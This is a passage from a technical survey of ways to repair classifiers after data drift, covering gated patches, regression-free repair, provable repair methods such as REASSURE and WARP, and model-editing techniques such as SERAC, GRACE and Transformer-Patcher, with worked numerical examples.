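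Suppose a new patch scores 60%, 76%, 85%, 90% and 93% on its first five batches and 94% after that, while a stored patch scores 94% from the start. The differences add up to 66 percentage points. The stored patch therefore raises average accuracy by 6.6 points if the old condition lasts ten batches, but by only 1.1 points if it lasts 60. A system that needs one labelled batch to recognise the condition loses the 34-point gain on the first batch, which is about half the total benefit.

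### New classes

Some drifts introduce a class that the base classifier has no label for, so it misclassifies every example of that class. A patch can have extra outputs for new classes, and it may learn them faster than the original network would. When the digits 5 to 9 replaced 0 to 4, Kauschke and Lehmann's ungated patch on a fully connected network recovered in 5.9 batches. Training every layer except the first and fine-tuning the whole network each took 28.2 batches. The patch's final accuracy was 95.4%, compared with 93.3% and 93.7%, respectively, for the other two methods.

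In that experiment, the labels identified the new classes from the first batch. In practice, somebody has to notice a new class before anyone can label it. *AdaDeepStream* (Chambers, Gaber and Ghomeshi, 2023) uses a convolutional network's internal activations to detect new classes with few labels.

One method trains a small decision tree on a compressed version of the network's activations and compares the tree's predictions with the network's. The two mostly agree on familiar images, but if the network wasn't trained on frogs, it might classify one as a cat while the tree classifies it as a bird. A drift detector monitors how often they disagree, and when disagreements become more common, a person labels the images from that period. The system then updates the network's last layers using these images and stored examples of recent classes.

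The method depends on images of a new class looking different from the old ones, which they usually do. A new class that closely resembled an old one could go unnoticed, so the earlier argument that unlabelled data cannot reveal every error still holds.

Chambers and colleagues tested AdaDeepStream on small photographs and pictures of clothing, withholding two of ten classes from training. Detection worked better when the two came from different categories, such as one animal and one vehicle. The researchers report 27% better accuracy than the next best way of updating the network and 24% better than the next best complete system. Some of this lead may reflect the goal of the test, because several of the competing methods are designed to retain every class they have learned, while AdaDeepStream concentrates on recent ones. Chambers (2024) later extended the use of activations to outliers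 and to drift among existing classes.

AdaDeepStream changes the base network, but its detection step would also work with a frozen one. The owner could use disagreements to decide which images to label, then train a patch with an output for the new class. The base classifier would still recognize the old classes, including any that had not appeared recently.

### Replacing the base classifier

Freezing the base classifier also protects the gate and the patch, which depend on its behaviour and can be disrupted even by an improvement to it. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes a correction cascade, in which an engineer adapts a model to a slightly different problem by training a second model that takes the first one's output and learns a small correction. Someone else may later add a third model to correct the second. Each model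 relies on the behaviour of those below it, so improving one can make the whole system worse. Eventually, nobody can improve any part without harming the rest, which Sculley and colleagues call an improvement deadlock.

The shop that sorts photographs of returned clothes could run into this problem. Its gate sends photographs of dark clothes to the patch because the old base classifier usually misclassifies them. The shop then replaces the base classifier with a better one but keeps the gate and the patch. The table shows how many of 1,000 garments each model classifies correctly.

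| Type of garment | Old base | New base | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 plain | 570 | 576 | Not used |
| 200 dark | 40 | 192 | 170 |
| 200 patterned | 180 | 150 | Not used |
| All 1,000 | 790 | 918 | |

With the old base classifier, the patched system gets 570 + 170 + 180 = 920 garments right. With the new one, it gets 576 + 170 + 150 = 896. The system's accuracy has fallen by 2.4 percentage points even though the base classifier's has risen by 12.8. The gate still sends dark clothes to the patch, although the new base classifier does better on them than the patch does, and it sends no patterned clothes to the patch.

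The damage would be greater in neural patching, where the gate and the patch take the network's activations as input. A new network may use different features, or the same features in a different order. The 40th activation might respond to dark fabric in the old network and to buttons in the new one, so the old gate and patch would be almost useless.

When the base classifier changes, the owner should retrain the patch as well as the gate. In the example, retraining only the gate would send dark clothes to the new base classifier, and the system would get 918 right, two fewer than before the improvement. Adding a new patch for patterned clothes that was right on 170 of the 200 would bring the total to 938.

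Retraining everything usually ought to work, but it doesn't always. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, show that an improvement to one model can make a later model worse even after the later one has been retrained. They found such cases in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians in stereo images. Their analysis gives three possible causes, all of which could affect a patch:

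- **Lost information.** A network that gets better at telling cats from dogs may start to represent all dogs alike. A patch that has to recognise breeds then has less to work with.
- **A model that is too simple.** The new base classifier may make fewer errors but in a more complicated pattern, which a small gate cannot represent.
- **Too few labels.** The gate might be able to represent the new pattern but need more examples to learn it.

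The last cause seems especially likely just after a drift, when labels are scarce. Before replacing a base classifier, an owner should therefore compare three systems on the same recent cases: the old patched system, the new base classifier alone, and the new base classifier with a retrained gate and patch. Kauschke and Lehmann never replaced the base classifier in their experiments, so their results don't show how often a new one would cause trouble.

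Limiting the number of patches also helps. The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) includes a method that removes redundant models from its pool. It also helps if every patch corrects the same frozen base classifier, as in Ensemble Patching. An owner can then change one patch without retraining the others, although the conductor may need retraining. If each new patch instead corrects the already patched system, a change to the first patch can disrupt all the later ones.

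An owner could decide which patches to retire by adapting a test that Sculley and colleagues recommend for a model's inputs, which is to remove one at a time and measure the difference. A patch for a condition that occurs every winter would have to be tested on winter data. Keeping unused patches also carries risk. In their discussion of obsolete code, Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because old code behaved unexpectedly.

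The most thorough way to retire patches is to replace them at the next full retraining. The owner adds the labelled cases that trained the patches to the main training data, trains a new base classifier and discards the patches. Similarly, one of Sculley and colleagues' remedies is to have the original model learn the corrections, using extra inputs that distinguish the cases. They offer this as engineering advice, without testing it in an experiment.

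The extra inputs are necessary when the same case has different correct answers under different conditions. If the shop accepts worn jeans in spring but rejects them before Christmas, a new classifier trained only on photographs would see similar jeans with contradictory labels. With the date as another input, it could learn both rules. If the shop has abandoned the spring rule for good, it should relabel or remove the old cases instead.

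## Repairing errors without breaking correct answers

A repair can raise a classifier's accuracy but introduce errors where people relied on its correct answers. When the shop replaced its base classifier, the new one was better overall but worse on patterned clothes. Patching, fine-tuning or directly editing the weights can have the same effect.

A regression is an input that the old classifier labelled correctly and the repaired one gets wrong. If a repair fixes F of N cases and breaks B others, accuracy changes by (F − B)/N. A repair with 50 fixes and no regressions therefore raises accuracy by the same amount as one with 500 fixes and 450 regressions, so some researchers also report the negative flip rate, B/N.

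*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case from a test on 10,000 small photographs. A method called Editable Training broke about 1,245 correct answers and fixed nearly as many wrong ones, so accuracy was almost unchanged at about 65.5%. The paper warns that doctors who are used to an old model's behavior may misdiagnose patients when an updated model makes unfamiliar mistakes.

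If R is the set of inputs whose answers a repair is meant to change, the repair is local when the original classifier f and the repaired classifier f′ satisfy f′(x) = f(x) for every x outside R. A local repair can still cause regressions by making correct answers inside R wrong, while a repair that isn't local may cause none if the answers it changes outside R were already wrong.

Freezing the base classifier doesn't prevent regressions, because the gate still sends its false alarms to the patch. In the earlier example, the base classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 cases and the gate is 90% accurate.

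| System | Errors fixed | Correct answers broken | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive patch, no gate | 92 | 72 | 92.0% |
| Exclusive patch, gated | 87 | 63 | 92.4% |
| Inclusive patch, gated | 83 | 7 | 97.6% |

All three systems are more accurate than the base classifier alone, but the first two break more than 60 correct answers, leaving net gains of 20 and 24. The third fixes slightly fewer errors but breaks far fewer correct answers.

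### A patch for one linear region

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) presents REASSURE, a method that also leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a patch. REASSURE derives the patch's gate from the geometry of the network instead of training it.

As long as the same units of a ReLU network are active (have outputs above zero), the network's output is a linear function of its input. A set of inputs that activate the same units is called a linear region. In one dimension it is an interval, and in two it is a polygon. REASSURE repairs one such region in four steps:

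1. Take an input that the network gets wrong and find its linear region A.
2. Find a linear correction p(x) = cx + d that makes f(x) + p(x) meet the owner's requirement everywhere in A. Among all such corrections, choose one whose largest value on A is as small as possible. This is a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly.
3. Build a support network g that equals 1 on A and falls to 0 just outside it. A setting γ controls how steeply it falls.
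4. Add h(x) = ReLU(p(x) + K·g(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K·g(x) − K) to the old output, where K is at least as large as |p(x)| for any possible input.

Inside A, g is 1 and the K terms cancel, which leaves ReLU(p) − ReLU(−p) = p. Where g is 0, neither ReLU receives a positive input, so h is 0. The effect is much like multiplying p by g, which a ReLU network can't do exactly because the product of two sloping lines is a curve.

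The bolt-sorting factory gives a one-dimensional example. Let x be the difference between a bolt's length and the target, in tenths of a millimetre, from 0 to 10. The classifier computes f(x) = 3 − ReLU(x − 2) and accepts a bolt if the score is positive, so it accepts differences below 5. The customer now refuses bolts with a difference above 2. The network has two linear regions. The score is 3 for x from 0 to 2, and 5 − x for x from 2 to 10.

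An inspector finds that the classifier wrongly accepted a bolt at x = 4. This point lies in a linear region that runs from 2 to 10, where the score must be at most 0. The highest score in the region is 3, at x = 2, so the constant correction p = −3 is enough, and K is 3. With γ = 10, the support network falls from 1 at x = 2 to 0 at x = 1.9.

| x | Old score | g | h | New score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
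| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Accept, as before |
| 1.95 | 3 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | Accept, as before |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | −3 | −1 | Refuse, now correct |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −2 | Refuse, now correct |
| 7 | −2 | 1 | −3 | −5 | Refuse, as before |

One faulty bolt was enough to correct the network's answers for every bolt between 2 and 5 without changing its correct answers below 2. But this worked only because the slope of the network's score happened to change at the new limit. A network with the score 5 − x over the whole range would have given the same answers before the repair, but it would have had only one linear region. Requiring "refuse" throughout that region would have made the factory refuse every good bolt.

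### What the proof covers

Fu and Li prove that REASSURE can always find a repair and that the repaired network meets the requirement. If the support network is steep enough, the output doesn't change in regions that don't touch A, and no neighbouring region goes from meeting the requirement to violating it. They also prove that the repaired network has the smallest maximum change in output of any network that is linear on A and meets the requirement there.

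Some of these guarantees are weaker than they sound. The proof requires a sufficiently steep support network, but Fu and Li leave finding a bound on the steepness to future work. The guarantee for neighbouring regions applies only to the requirement being enforced. If the factory wants a safety margin and asks for a score of at most −1, the correction becomes −4, and bolts between 1.975 and 2, which the customer would take, change from "accept" to "refuse". A steeper support network would narrow this range but never eliminate it.

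For a drifted classifier, the main limitation is that the proof assumes the owner has listed every faulty region. One of Fu and Li's experiments suggests that a repair may do little outside the listed regions. They repaired a digit classifier on images it had misclassified in the MNIST test set, then measured its accuracy on the same test set. Accuracy rose from 98.0% to 98.1% after 10 repairs, 98.5% after 50 and 99.0% after 100. The test set has 10,000 images, so the 100 repaired images account for the whole one-point gain, and the remaining errors presumably lay in regions without a patch.

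If the owner of the NIST-flip classifier repaired it on a thousand upside-down letters, the next upside-down letter would probably fall into another region. The proof would still hold, but it would give no information about accuracy on the next batch.

The method is better suited to requirements that an owner can state for a whole area of inputs. Fu and Li also repaired a small network that advises pilots how to avoid a collision. They required it to advise "strong right" when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. The network has only three inputs, so they could list all 87 faulty regions. Repairing them took about 2.5 seconds, hardly changed accuracy, and broke none of the 79 correct regions they checked, which covered aircraft approaching from the right.

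With large images, the linear programme becomes too big, so Fu and Li start REASSURE's patch at a later layer, much as neural patching uses an engagement layer. The patch is then local only in that layer's feature space, so it can affect very different images that have similar features. When they repaired a photograph classifier's errors on 50 images this way, its accuracy on other images fell from 83.1% to 81.3%. A study by You and colleagues also found that REASSURE broke correct answers on 0.14% of test digits, or about 7 out of 5,000. In their experience, REASSURE needs several fully connected layers in a row, so it was probably correcting features in their tests too.

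### Provable changes to the weights

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, guarantee a repair by changing existing weights instead of adding a patch. This is difficult in a ReLU network because changing a weight changes the output within a linear region and can also move the region's borders. They therefore split the network into two copies. The first determines which units are active. The second computes the output using that pattern of active units, and the repair changes only the second copy's weights.

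If the repair changes only one layer of the second copy, the output for each input is a linear function of the changes. A linear programme can then find the smallest change that meets all the requirements, or show that no change to that layer can meet them.

In their one-dimensional example, the network outputs −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. The repair must bring the first output to between −1 and −0.8, and the second to between −0.2 and 0. If u and v are the changes to two of the weights, then

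output at 0.5 = −0.5 − 0.5u

output at 1.5 = −1 − 1.5u + 1.5v

The smallest solution is u = 0.6 and v = 1.13, which gives −0.8 and −0.2 as required. It also changes the outputs for other inputs, and the smallest change to the weights isn't necessarily the smallest change to the outputs. At x = 2 the output is −1 − 2u + 2v, so it rises from −1 to about 0.07, a bigger change than at either repaired input. At x = 1, where two regions meet, the output now jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47.

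The guarantee can cover infinitely many inputs if they lie on a line or in some other simple shape. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe a digit classifier whose accuracy drops from 96.5% to 20% in fog, which resembles a sudden drift. Their method can repair the classifier along the whole line between a clear image and its foggy version, so that it is right at every level of fog in between. But a new digit photographed in fog isn't on any of those lines, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

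Fu and Li compared Sotoudeh and Thakur's method with REASSURE. After 100 digits were repaired, the classifier's accuracy was 96.1% with Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, 99.0% with REASSURE and 81.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. Retraining with the original data also reached 99.0%. On the collision-avoidance network, Sotoudeh and Thakur's method repaired all 87 regions, but accuracy fell to 85.6%.

### Listing the answers to preserve

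In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the owner list correct answers to preserve as well as errors to fix. They repaired transformers that classify text, including one that labels reviews as positive or negative. The errors were on sentences altered to fool the classifier.

WARP changes one layer, just before the output layer. For each case, it calculates the gap between the score of the desired class and the highest score of any other class. A positive gap means that the classifier gives the desired answer. For small changes β to the weights, the new gap is approximately the old gap plus a·β, where a measures how sensitive that case is to each change. WARP then solves a quadratic programme, which minimises a sum of squares under linear constraints:

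minimise (ρ/2)·‖β‖² + λ·(sum of all ξᵢ)

- For each error to fix: old gap + aᵢ·β + ξᵢ ≥ 1
- For each answer to preserve: old gap + aⱼ·β ≥ 0.3

Each ξᵢ is zero or more and lets an error fall short of its target. The weights ρ and λ set the penalties for changing the network and for missing a target. Because the linear approximation holds only for small changes, WARP solves the problem, recalculates the gaps and repeats until every error is fixed.

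Suppose we choose only one number, β. An error has a gap of −2 and a sensitivity of 4, so β must be at least 0.75. At β = 0.75, a correct answer on the list with a gap of 1.5 and a sensitivity of −1 stays correct, because its gap falls only to 0.75. Another correct answer has the same initial gap but a sensitivity of −3, and it is not on the list. Its gap falls to −0.75, so it becomes a regression.

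The same thing happened on a larger scale in the experiments. For the transformer DistilBERT, WARP fixed all 108 listed errors and preserved all 800 listed answers. Hsu and colleagues then tested the repaired network on 2,000 other reviews, all of which it had classified correctly just before this step. It now got only 91.4% of them right, a total of 172 regressions. The number of regressions depended heavily on the length of the list.

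| Answers to preserve | Ordinary reviews still correct | New altered sentences correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 79.5% |
| 50 | 52.9% | 76.9% |
| 200 | 79.8% | 72.0% |
| 800 | 91.4% | 69.0% |
| 2,400 | 95.8% | 64.3% |

When the repair had no list of answers to preserve, it reversed almost every answer. A longer list protected more of the old answers but fixed fewer new errors. The original network was right on 98.2% of ordinary reviews and 22.3% of altered sentences. Compared with that network, the version repaired with 800 preserved answers improves overall accuracy only if more than about 13% of inputs are altered. With 2,400 preserved answers, the threshold falls to about 5%.

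An owner could make the list long with little effort, because WARP preserves the network's own earlier predictions and so needs the old inputs but not labels for them. The constraints on preserved answers are only approximate. In the second transformer, BERT, 14 of the 800 listed reviews ended up slightly below the required gap, although all of them were still classified correctly.

### How often repairs break correct answers

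The comparison by You and colleagues covered 16 repair methods and five image classifiers, ranging from an 8-layer network for digits to a 249-layer network for 1,000 kinds of object. They used separate data for repairing a network, choosing among repaired versions and testing the result, because earlier studies had not always kept these data separate. They ran each method three times.

| What the method adjusts | Methods | Share of errors fixed | Negative flip rate |
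|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 6 | 14.82% | 1.94% |
| Particular layers | 2 | 5.99% | 0.94% |
| Particular neurons | 8 | 7.32% | 1.72% |

The last two columns have different denominators. The paper's formula for the repair rate divides by all test cases, but the reported values make sense only as shares of the errors. For a classifier that is right 90% of the time, 14.82% of the errors is about 1.5% of all cases. In this case, a repair with the average figures for whole-model methods would break more answers than it fixed.

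Repairs fixed more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy in only 11 of 63 combinations of method and dataset, and ten of the 11 involved whole-model methods. Methods that changed the network more tended to fix more errors and cause more regressions. Larger networks were also harder to repair. A method called Apricot fixed over 70% of the errors in the small digit network but only 2.62% in an 18-layer network for photographs. On the largest network, it lowered accuracy by more than 10%.

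A study by You and colleagues had some success combining the old model's answers with the repaired model's, for example by averaging their confidence. In the case they show in detail, this reduced regressions and kept accuracy fairly high. An owner who has frozen the base classifier could easily try this. The study didn't include drift, so the repairs may do better or worse when the new data differ from the old.

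In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025), a team at Fujitsu simulated drift and set the stricter goal of causing no regressions. They repaired a network that sorts images of cars into seven classes, using a dataset of 10,186 images. Their method first looks for weights that strongly affect the misclassified images but not the correctly classified ones. It then searches for better values for those weights, using a score that rewards repairs and penalises regressions. They tried 66 settings by hand and ran each ten times.

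The results depended on which images were being repaired. Repairs for partly hidden cars avoided a loss of overall accuracy but couldn't avoid regressions, which are images classified correctly before the repair and incorrectly after it. For cars seen from the front or back, some settings caused no regressions, though accuracy rose only slightly. When drift was simulated by making front and back views rare in the training data and common in the repair data, some settings again caused no regressions, but even fewer repairs succeeded than without drift.

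When Nakagawa and colleagues allowed no regressions on either the training or the test data, the number of repairs was very small, such as 0 or 1. Some of the repaired networks had almost the same weights as before. An unchanged network has no regressions, so the number of regressions means little without the number of repairs.

Checking more correct images during the search made regressions more common. The score includes the share of checked images that stay correct, multiplied by a weight of 6 in this test. One regression therefore lowers the score by 0.012 (6/500) when 500 images are checked, but by only 0.006 when 1,000 are, so the search accepts regressions more readily. Raising the weight along with the number of images should prevent this.

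A test without regressions doesn't prove that a repair is harmless. If a repair breaks 0.6% of correct answers, a test on 500 of them will show no regressions about 5% of the time. Nakagawa and colleagues also highlight the settings that caused the fewest regressions on their test data, so those settings might do somewhat worse on new images.

### Language models that edit weights directly

A recent alternative is to have a language model read a network's weights and rewrite a few of them. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 on small networks that screen requests for radiotherapy plans. Each network takes eight numbers and classifies a request as suitable for automated planning or needing a specialist's attention. A written protocol with four rules defines the correct answer.

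In one experiment, a flaw was planted in each of 18 networks through the training data. A language model received the protocol and the raw weights as text, but had no data, tools or way to run code. It repaired 16 of the 18 networks, changing a median of 3 of the 433 parameters (weights and biases, the constants that each unit adds to its sum). In 14 of the 16, the repair made no correct answer wrong on the roughly 420,000 test requests.

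Three of the networks imitate an outdated classifier. The protocol requires a specialist whenever the requested limit on the spinal cord dose is below the lowest dose the patient's anatomy allows, but these networks learned an older rule that required one only for shortfalls of more than 3 gray (the unit of radiation dose). The neuron that detects the problem switches on at a shortfall of about −10b/w gray, where b is its bias and w is its weight on the lowest achievable dose. If w is 2 and b is −0.54, it switches on at 2.7 gray. Changing b to 0 makes it switch on at any shortfall.

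The language model found this kind of flaw in all three networks and repaired them by changing 3, 1 and 2 biases. The repairs broke 2, 18 and 0 correct decisions. All 20 involved requests close to the threshold, which the repaired networks sent to a specialist unnecessarily. The drift was very simple, with one rule shifted by the same amount each time.

Nusrat and Nusrat also fine-tuned the same networks on 200,000 requests labelled according to the protocol. They used two training schedules and ran each five times per network.

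| Repair | Networks repaired | Parameters changed | Correct decisions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 16 of 18 | 1 to 53 | 0 to 18 (median 0) |
| Fine-tuning, constant learning rate | 18 of 18 | 378 to 431 | 0 to 2,538 (median 32) |
| Fine-tuning, original schedule | 18 of 18 | 432 or 433 | 0 to 114 (median 3) |

The row for the language model covers only its successful repairs. Fine-tuning took a few seconds at most, fixed every network and, with the original schedule, broke few correct decisions. However, it relied on plentiful labels, which were easy to get here only because a short program can apply the protocol. The language model's repairs have the advantage of changing just three numbers, which a person can check.

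Changing only a few parameters can still break many correct decisions. The language model changed a single parameter in one network that it failed to repair, and broke 1,181 correct decisions. It also wrongly reported a flaw in a healthy network, where its two-parameter edit broke 2,018 correct decisions. In both cases it had used up its allowance for reasoning and was forced to answer. It cleared only two of five healthy networks before its allowance ran out.

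Some successful repairs also depended on the precision of the computer's arithmetic. The language model sometimes wrote weights of 100,000 or more, which are too large for the 16-bit numbers that many systems use for speed. In that format, most of the networks with such weights sent every request to automated planning, including those that needed a specialist.

The largest networks in the study had 4,801 parameters. The language model repaired all four of the larger networks, but they contained only one type of flaw, which a simple statistic on the weights could also find. Nusrat and Nusrat mention an earlier experiment in which another language model, GPT-6 Astra, changed 6,073 of the 171,664 weights in a network that drives a simulated car, and so repaired it.

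Printing a network as text takes about ten characters per parameter, so Kauschke and Lehmann's convolutional network for NIST, with about 1.6 million weights, would take about 16 million characters. Its owner would also have to describe the correct answers in words, and nobody can write a four-rule protocol for recognising a handwritten letter.

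## Model editing: deciding which inputs a correction covers

An owner can check that a repair is local only after someone has decided which inputs it should affect. This decision is a central problem in model editing, the practice of making a targeted change to a trained model without retraining it, usually to correct one mistake or update one fact. Most of the research concerns language models, but anyone designing a gate in front of a patch faces the same problem.

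*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines the edit scope as the set of inputs whose correct answer the edit affects. Suppose an edit sets the answer to "Who is the UK prime minister?" to "Boris Johnson". Rewordings of the question are in scope, and so is "True or false: Theresa May is the UK prime minister", although its correct answer is "false" rather than a name. A question about a mountain is out of scope.

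Researchers usually run three tests:

- **Reliability:** the edited input gets its new answer.
- **Generality:** other inputs in the scope also get their correct new answers.
- **Locality:** inputs outside the scope keep their old answers.

Papers define locality differently. *Transformer-Patcher* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) measures accuracy on inputs outside the edit's scope, so an edit that replaces one wrong answer there with another does not lower the score.

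The choice of test inputs matters at least as much. An edit can easily leave the answer to a random question unchanged, so Mitchell and colleagues also test near misses, such as a question about the class of one warship after an edit about the class of another.

### A few known mistakes or a changed distribution

An edit scope is the set of inputs that one correction covers, and the error region is the set of all inputs the base classifier now gets wrong. Editing would repair a drifted classifier only if the scopes of all the corrections together covered the error region.

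An editor can pass all three tests and still leave most of a classifier's errors in place. At the shop that sorts returned clothes, the classifier misjudges 1,500 of 10,000 photographs a week after the move to a new warehouse. Suppose an editor corrects 200 reported mistakes and passes all three tests perfectly. If each correction also prevents one error a week on similar photographs, next week's errors fall to 1,300, and accuracy rises only from 85% to 87%. Each correction would have to prevent 3.5 errors a week to match the ungated patch, which brought the error rate down to 8%.

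Each fact has its own scope, so correcting the name of one country's prime minister should not change another's. But the shop's errors share a cause, the new lighting. A patch trained on all the recent photographs can learn the lighting's general effect, while an editor that treats each mistake separately may not.

### Corrections behind a gate

Three methods from 2022 use a gate to determine whether a correction applies to an input, so adding a correction doesn't change the base model's weights. They are SERAC (Mitchell and colleagues), GRACE (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, *Aging with GRACE*), and written patches (Murty, Manning and colleagues, *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*).

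| Method | What acts as the gate | What acts as the patch |
|---|---|---|
| SERAC | A classifier that compares the input with every stored correction | A second model that reads the input and the most relevant correction |
| GRACE | A maximum distance from the activations of a corrected input | Stored activations that replace one layer's output |
| Natural-language patches | A network that estimates whether a written condition holds | A network that reads the input and the written correction |

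SERAC stores corrections as text in a memory. For each new input, the scope classifier estimates the probability that each stored correction covers it. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, the second model produces the output. Otherwise, the base model does. The base model can be a black box, as in the first version of patching.

With ten corrections at a time, SERAC correctly answered 91% of in-scope questions in a test with hard cases, compared with 52% for the best competing method. The remaining errors came mostly from the gate, which recognised 98.5% of the easy in-scope questions but only 85.5% of the hard ones. The second model could answer 98.7% of those hard questions correctly. In a fact-checking test, the gate wrongly applied corrections to 29% of closely related claims.

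SERAC's gate, unlike Kauschke and Lehmann's, learns what counts as related to a correction before any correction arrives. It trains on example edits, each with inputs inside and outside its scope. The owner of a drifted classifier would rarely have such examples, because the drift determines which cases belong together.

### A radius that is too small or too large

GRACE needs only the corrected cases. For each correction, it stores a key (the input's activations just before a chosen layer), a value to replace that layer's output, and a radius. When an input arrives, GRACE finds the nearest key. If the distance is smaller than that key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output and the later frozen layers finish the computation. Otherwise the network runs as usual.

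A new correction changes the store in one of three ways:

1. If the input is farther from the nearest key than that key's radius plus the default radius, GRACE adds an entry with the default radius.
2. If it is closer and has the same correct label as the nearest key, GRACE enlarges that key's radius.
3. If it is closer but has a different label, GRACE adds an entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys.

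Suppose the chosen layer in the shop's classifier has two activations. The classifier rejects a dark jacket that the shop could resell, and an employee corrects the mistake. The table shows the classifier's answers for three photographs at different default radii.

| Photograph | Activations | Distance from key | Correct answer | Radius 0.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected jacket | (4, 3) | 0 | Resell | Resell | Resell | Resell |
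| Second jacket | (4.9, 4.2) | 1.5 | Resell | Reject | Resell | Resell |
| Torn coat | (5.5, 5) | 2.5 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Resell |

With a radius of 0.5, the correction covers little besides the original photograph, so the second jacket needs its own correction, which adds another entry. With a radius of 3, the correction also covers the torn coat, so the shop sells damaged goods that the base classifier would have rejected.

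Correcting the coat makes the classifier reject the second jacket again. The two keys are 2.5 apart and have different labels, so both radii become 1.25, and the second jacket is only 1.0 from the coat's key. A radius of 2 would have avoided these problems, but the shop can't know that from one corrected jacket.

Hartvigsen and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they edited a question-answering model on 1,000 inputs. With a radius of 0.1, the store grew to 547 entries, and 60% of the held-out rewordings fell within the radius of at least one entry. Larger radii covered more rewordings with fewer entries but lowered accuracy on the original task. Edits at middle layers generalised better than edits at early or late ones, presumably because the middle layers placed questions with the same meaning closer together. An engagement layer for a gate needs the same property.

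### Conditions written in words

A natural-language patch has the form "if c, then q", such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". The gate g estimates the probability that condition c holds for an input x. A second network I predicts the label from x and q, and the system mixes its prediction with that of the base model f:

output = g(x, c) · I(x, q) + [1 − g(x, c)] · f(x)

Suppose a reviewer writes that the tacos were the bomb. The base model gives the review a 20% chance of being positive, the second network gives it 95%, and the gate's value is 0.9. The combined probability is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20, or 87.5%. For a report of a bomb in a restaurant, the gate should be close to 0, which leaves the base model's prediction almost unchanged.

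Both added networks learn from artificial examples before deployment, so a developer can later add a patch without further training. But they share an encoder, the part that processes the text, with the base model, so training them changes the base model too. An owner couldn't use the method in this form if the classifier must stay exactly as it is.

On restaurant reviews containing slang, the preliminary training alone lowered accuracy from 89.1% to 88.6%, and a handful of patches then raised it to 93.2%. The patches caused no errors on 67 control sentences that used the slang words in their ordinary senses.

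A harder task was to decide whether a text describes two people as married. Seven patches together raised the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 65.5 to 72.9. Six of the seven left the score below 65.5 when used alone, partly because the preliminary training had already lowered it to 61.4. Murty and colleagues found that the gate's probabilities were poorly calibrated, so a single patch often applied where it shouldn't. With all seven available, the system used the patch with the highest probability, which was often a better choice. A gate's probabilities can therefore rank patches well but still be a poor guide to whether any patch should apply.

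Fine-tuning needed more than 100 labelled examples to match the patches on the marriage task. It needed only 16 on the slang reviews, but accuracy on the control sentences fell. A written condition could replace many labelled examples when the owner can describe the drift, such as a new rule for classifying complaints. It would be much less useful for upside-down letters or new lighting.

### Adding a neuron for each mistake

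Transformer-Patcher freezes the original weights, as SERAC and GRACE do, but it extends the network instead of placing a separate gate around it. For each mistake, Huang and colleagues add one neuron to the last feedforward layer of a transformer. (If a model generates text, they add one for each wrong token, which is a word or part of a word.) For activations q, the layer's new output is

old output + a · v, where a = ReLU(q · k + b)

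The key k and the bias b act as the gate by determining which inputs activate the neuron, and the value v acts as the patch. Training pushes the activation a above zero for the mistake and towards zero for up to 40,000 other cases stored in a memory.

With this memory, the edited model kept 99.6% of its original test accuracy in a question-answering test with about 139 mistakes per run. Without it, the model kept only 15%, because the new neurons also responded to unrelated questions.

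In a longer test, the original model would have answered 2,766 of 5,317 questions wrongly. With Transformer-Patcher correcting each mistake as it occurred, the model made only 2,308 mistakes, so earlier corrections had prevented some later errors. But the edited model lost about 5% of its original accuracy on separate test questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the two sets of questions came from different distributions. A variant of SERAC made 3,558 mistakes on the first set and lost about 31% of its accuracy on the test questions, even though it also has a gate.

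### Rewriting a rule in an image classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, changed the weights of an image classifier so that it would treat snowy roads like ordinary ones. They took one photograph of a police van on a road and replaced the road with a snow texture. They recorded a chosen layer's input features for the snowy area and its output features for the original road. Then, without using class labels, they adjusted the layer's weights so that the snow input produced the road output.

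The adjustment has a restricted form:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ

Here W holds the old weights, d is the main direction of the snow features, C describes how features normally vary together, and the method sets Λ. For features k, the layer's output before its activation function changes by Λ multiplied by the number dᵀC⁻¹k. This number scales the edit gradually, so the output changes little for features unrelated to snow, but nothing switches the edit off completely.

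Santurkar and colleagues tested the edit on about 130 real photographs taken in snow, covering seven classes including fire trucks, school buses and traffic lights. Accuracy improved across several classes, although the edit had used only an altered picture of a police van. Fine-tuning on the same picture didn't help.

They also checked the 246 standard test images that contained snow, where snow might be a useful clue, as in pictures of skis. Accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a net loss of three correct predictions. The drop is small, but an owner whose classifier needs snow to distinguish certain classes might not accept it.

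A larger test used existing images with altered objects and backgrounds, such as vehicles given wooden wheels. With three example pairs from one class, editing often reduced errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points. The test included only settings that lowered overall accuracy by at most 0.25%. Fine-tuning corrected the class used for training, but in other classes it usually caused more errors than it fixed.

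Of these methods, this one comes closest to repairing a simple drift, because one edit covers a visual change wherever it occurs. But the owner has to know what has changed and produce matching pictures with and without the change. That is possible for snow, but much harder when the only sign of drift is falling accuracy.

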